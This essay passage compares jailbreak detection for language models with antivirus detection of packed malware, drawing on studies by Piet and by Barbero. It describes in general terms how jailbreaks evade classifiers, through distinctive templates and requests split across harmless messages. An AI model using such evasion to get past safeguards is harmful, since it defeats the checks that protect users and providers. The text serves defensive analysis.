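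Jailbreaks are the part of AI traffic that most resembles malware. Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software and divide a malicious prompt into an exploit, which gets past the model's training, and a payload, which is the harmful request. A packed program similarly wraps malicious code in a packer. In both cases, the attacker changes the form to evade a detector but keeps the harmful purpose.

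Attackers reuse successful jailbreak templates with different requests, just as malware writers use the same packer for different programs. Unusual disguises are harder to detect in both settings. Classifiers were less likely to detect jailbreaks with distinctive strategies, and a malware classifier trained on widely available packers missed much of the packed malware already in circulation, where custom packers are common. Harmless users also produce inputs that look suspicious. A game company may pack its software to stop cheating, and a novelist may ask a model to speak as a murderer.

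Some defences transfer for the same reasons. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate detector can be updated every week, like an antivirus product. Testing what a prompt makes a model do resembles running a program in a sandbox.

A packed program has to restore its original instructions before it can run them, so a defender who watches it run may recover the code, but a disguised prompt doesn't have to contain an original to recover. A request can also be spread over several messages that are harmless on their own, and the same words may get a harmful answer from one model and a refusal from another. Piet and colleagues studied only single, human-written prompts that work with many requests. These are the jailbreaks most like reusable packers, so the study's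 good results may not extend to disguises written for a single request.

The similarity also holds only for attacks. Barbero and colleagues attribute most of their classifier's decline to changes in malware, so a security team has some reason to suspect an unfamiliar app. But much of the shift in AI traffic comes from ordinary new uses, as when teachers start uploading handwritten homework, programmers adopt a new library, or a service opens in another country. After such a change, a novelty detector may work as intended and still flag thousands of people whose requests the provider wants to answer.
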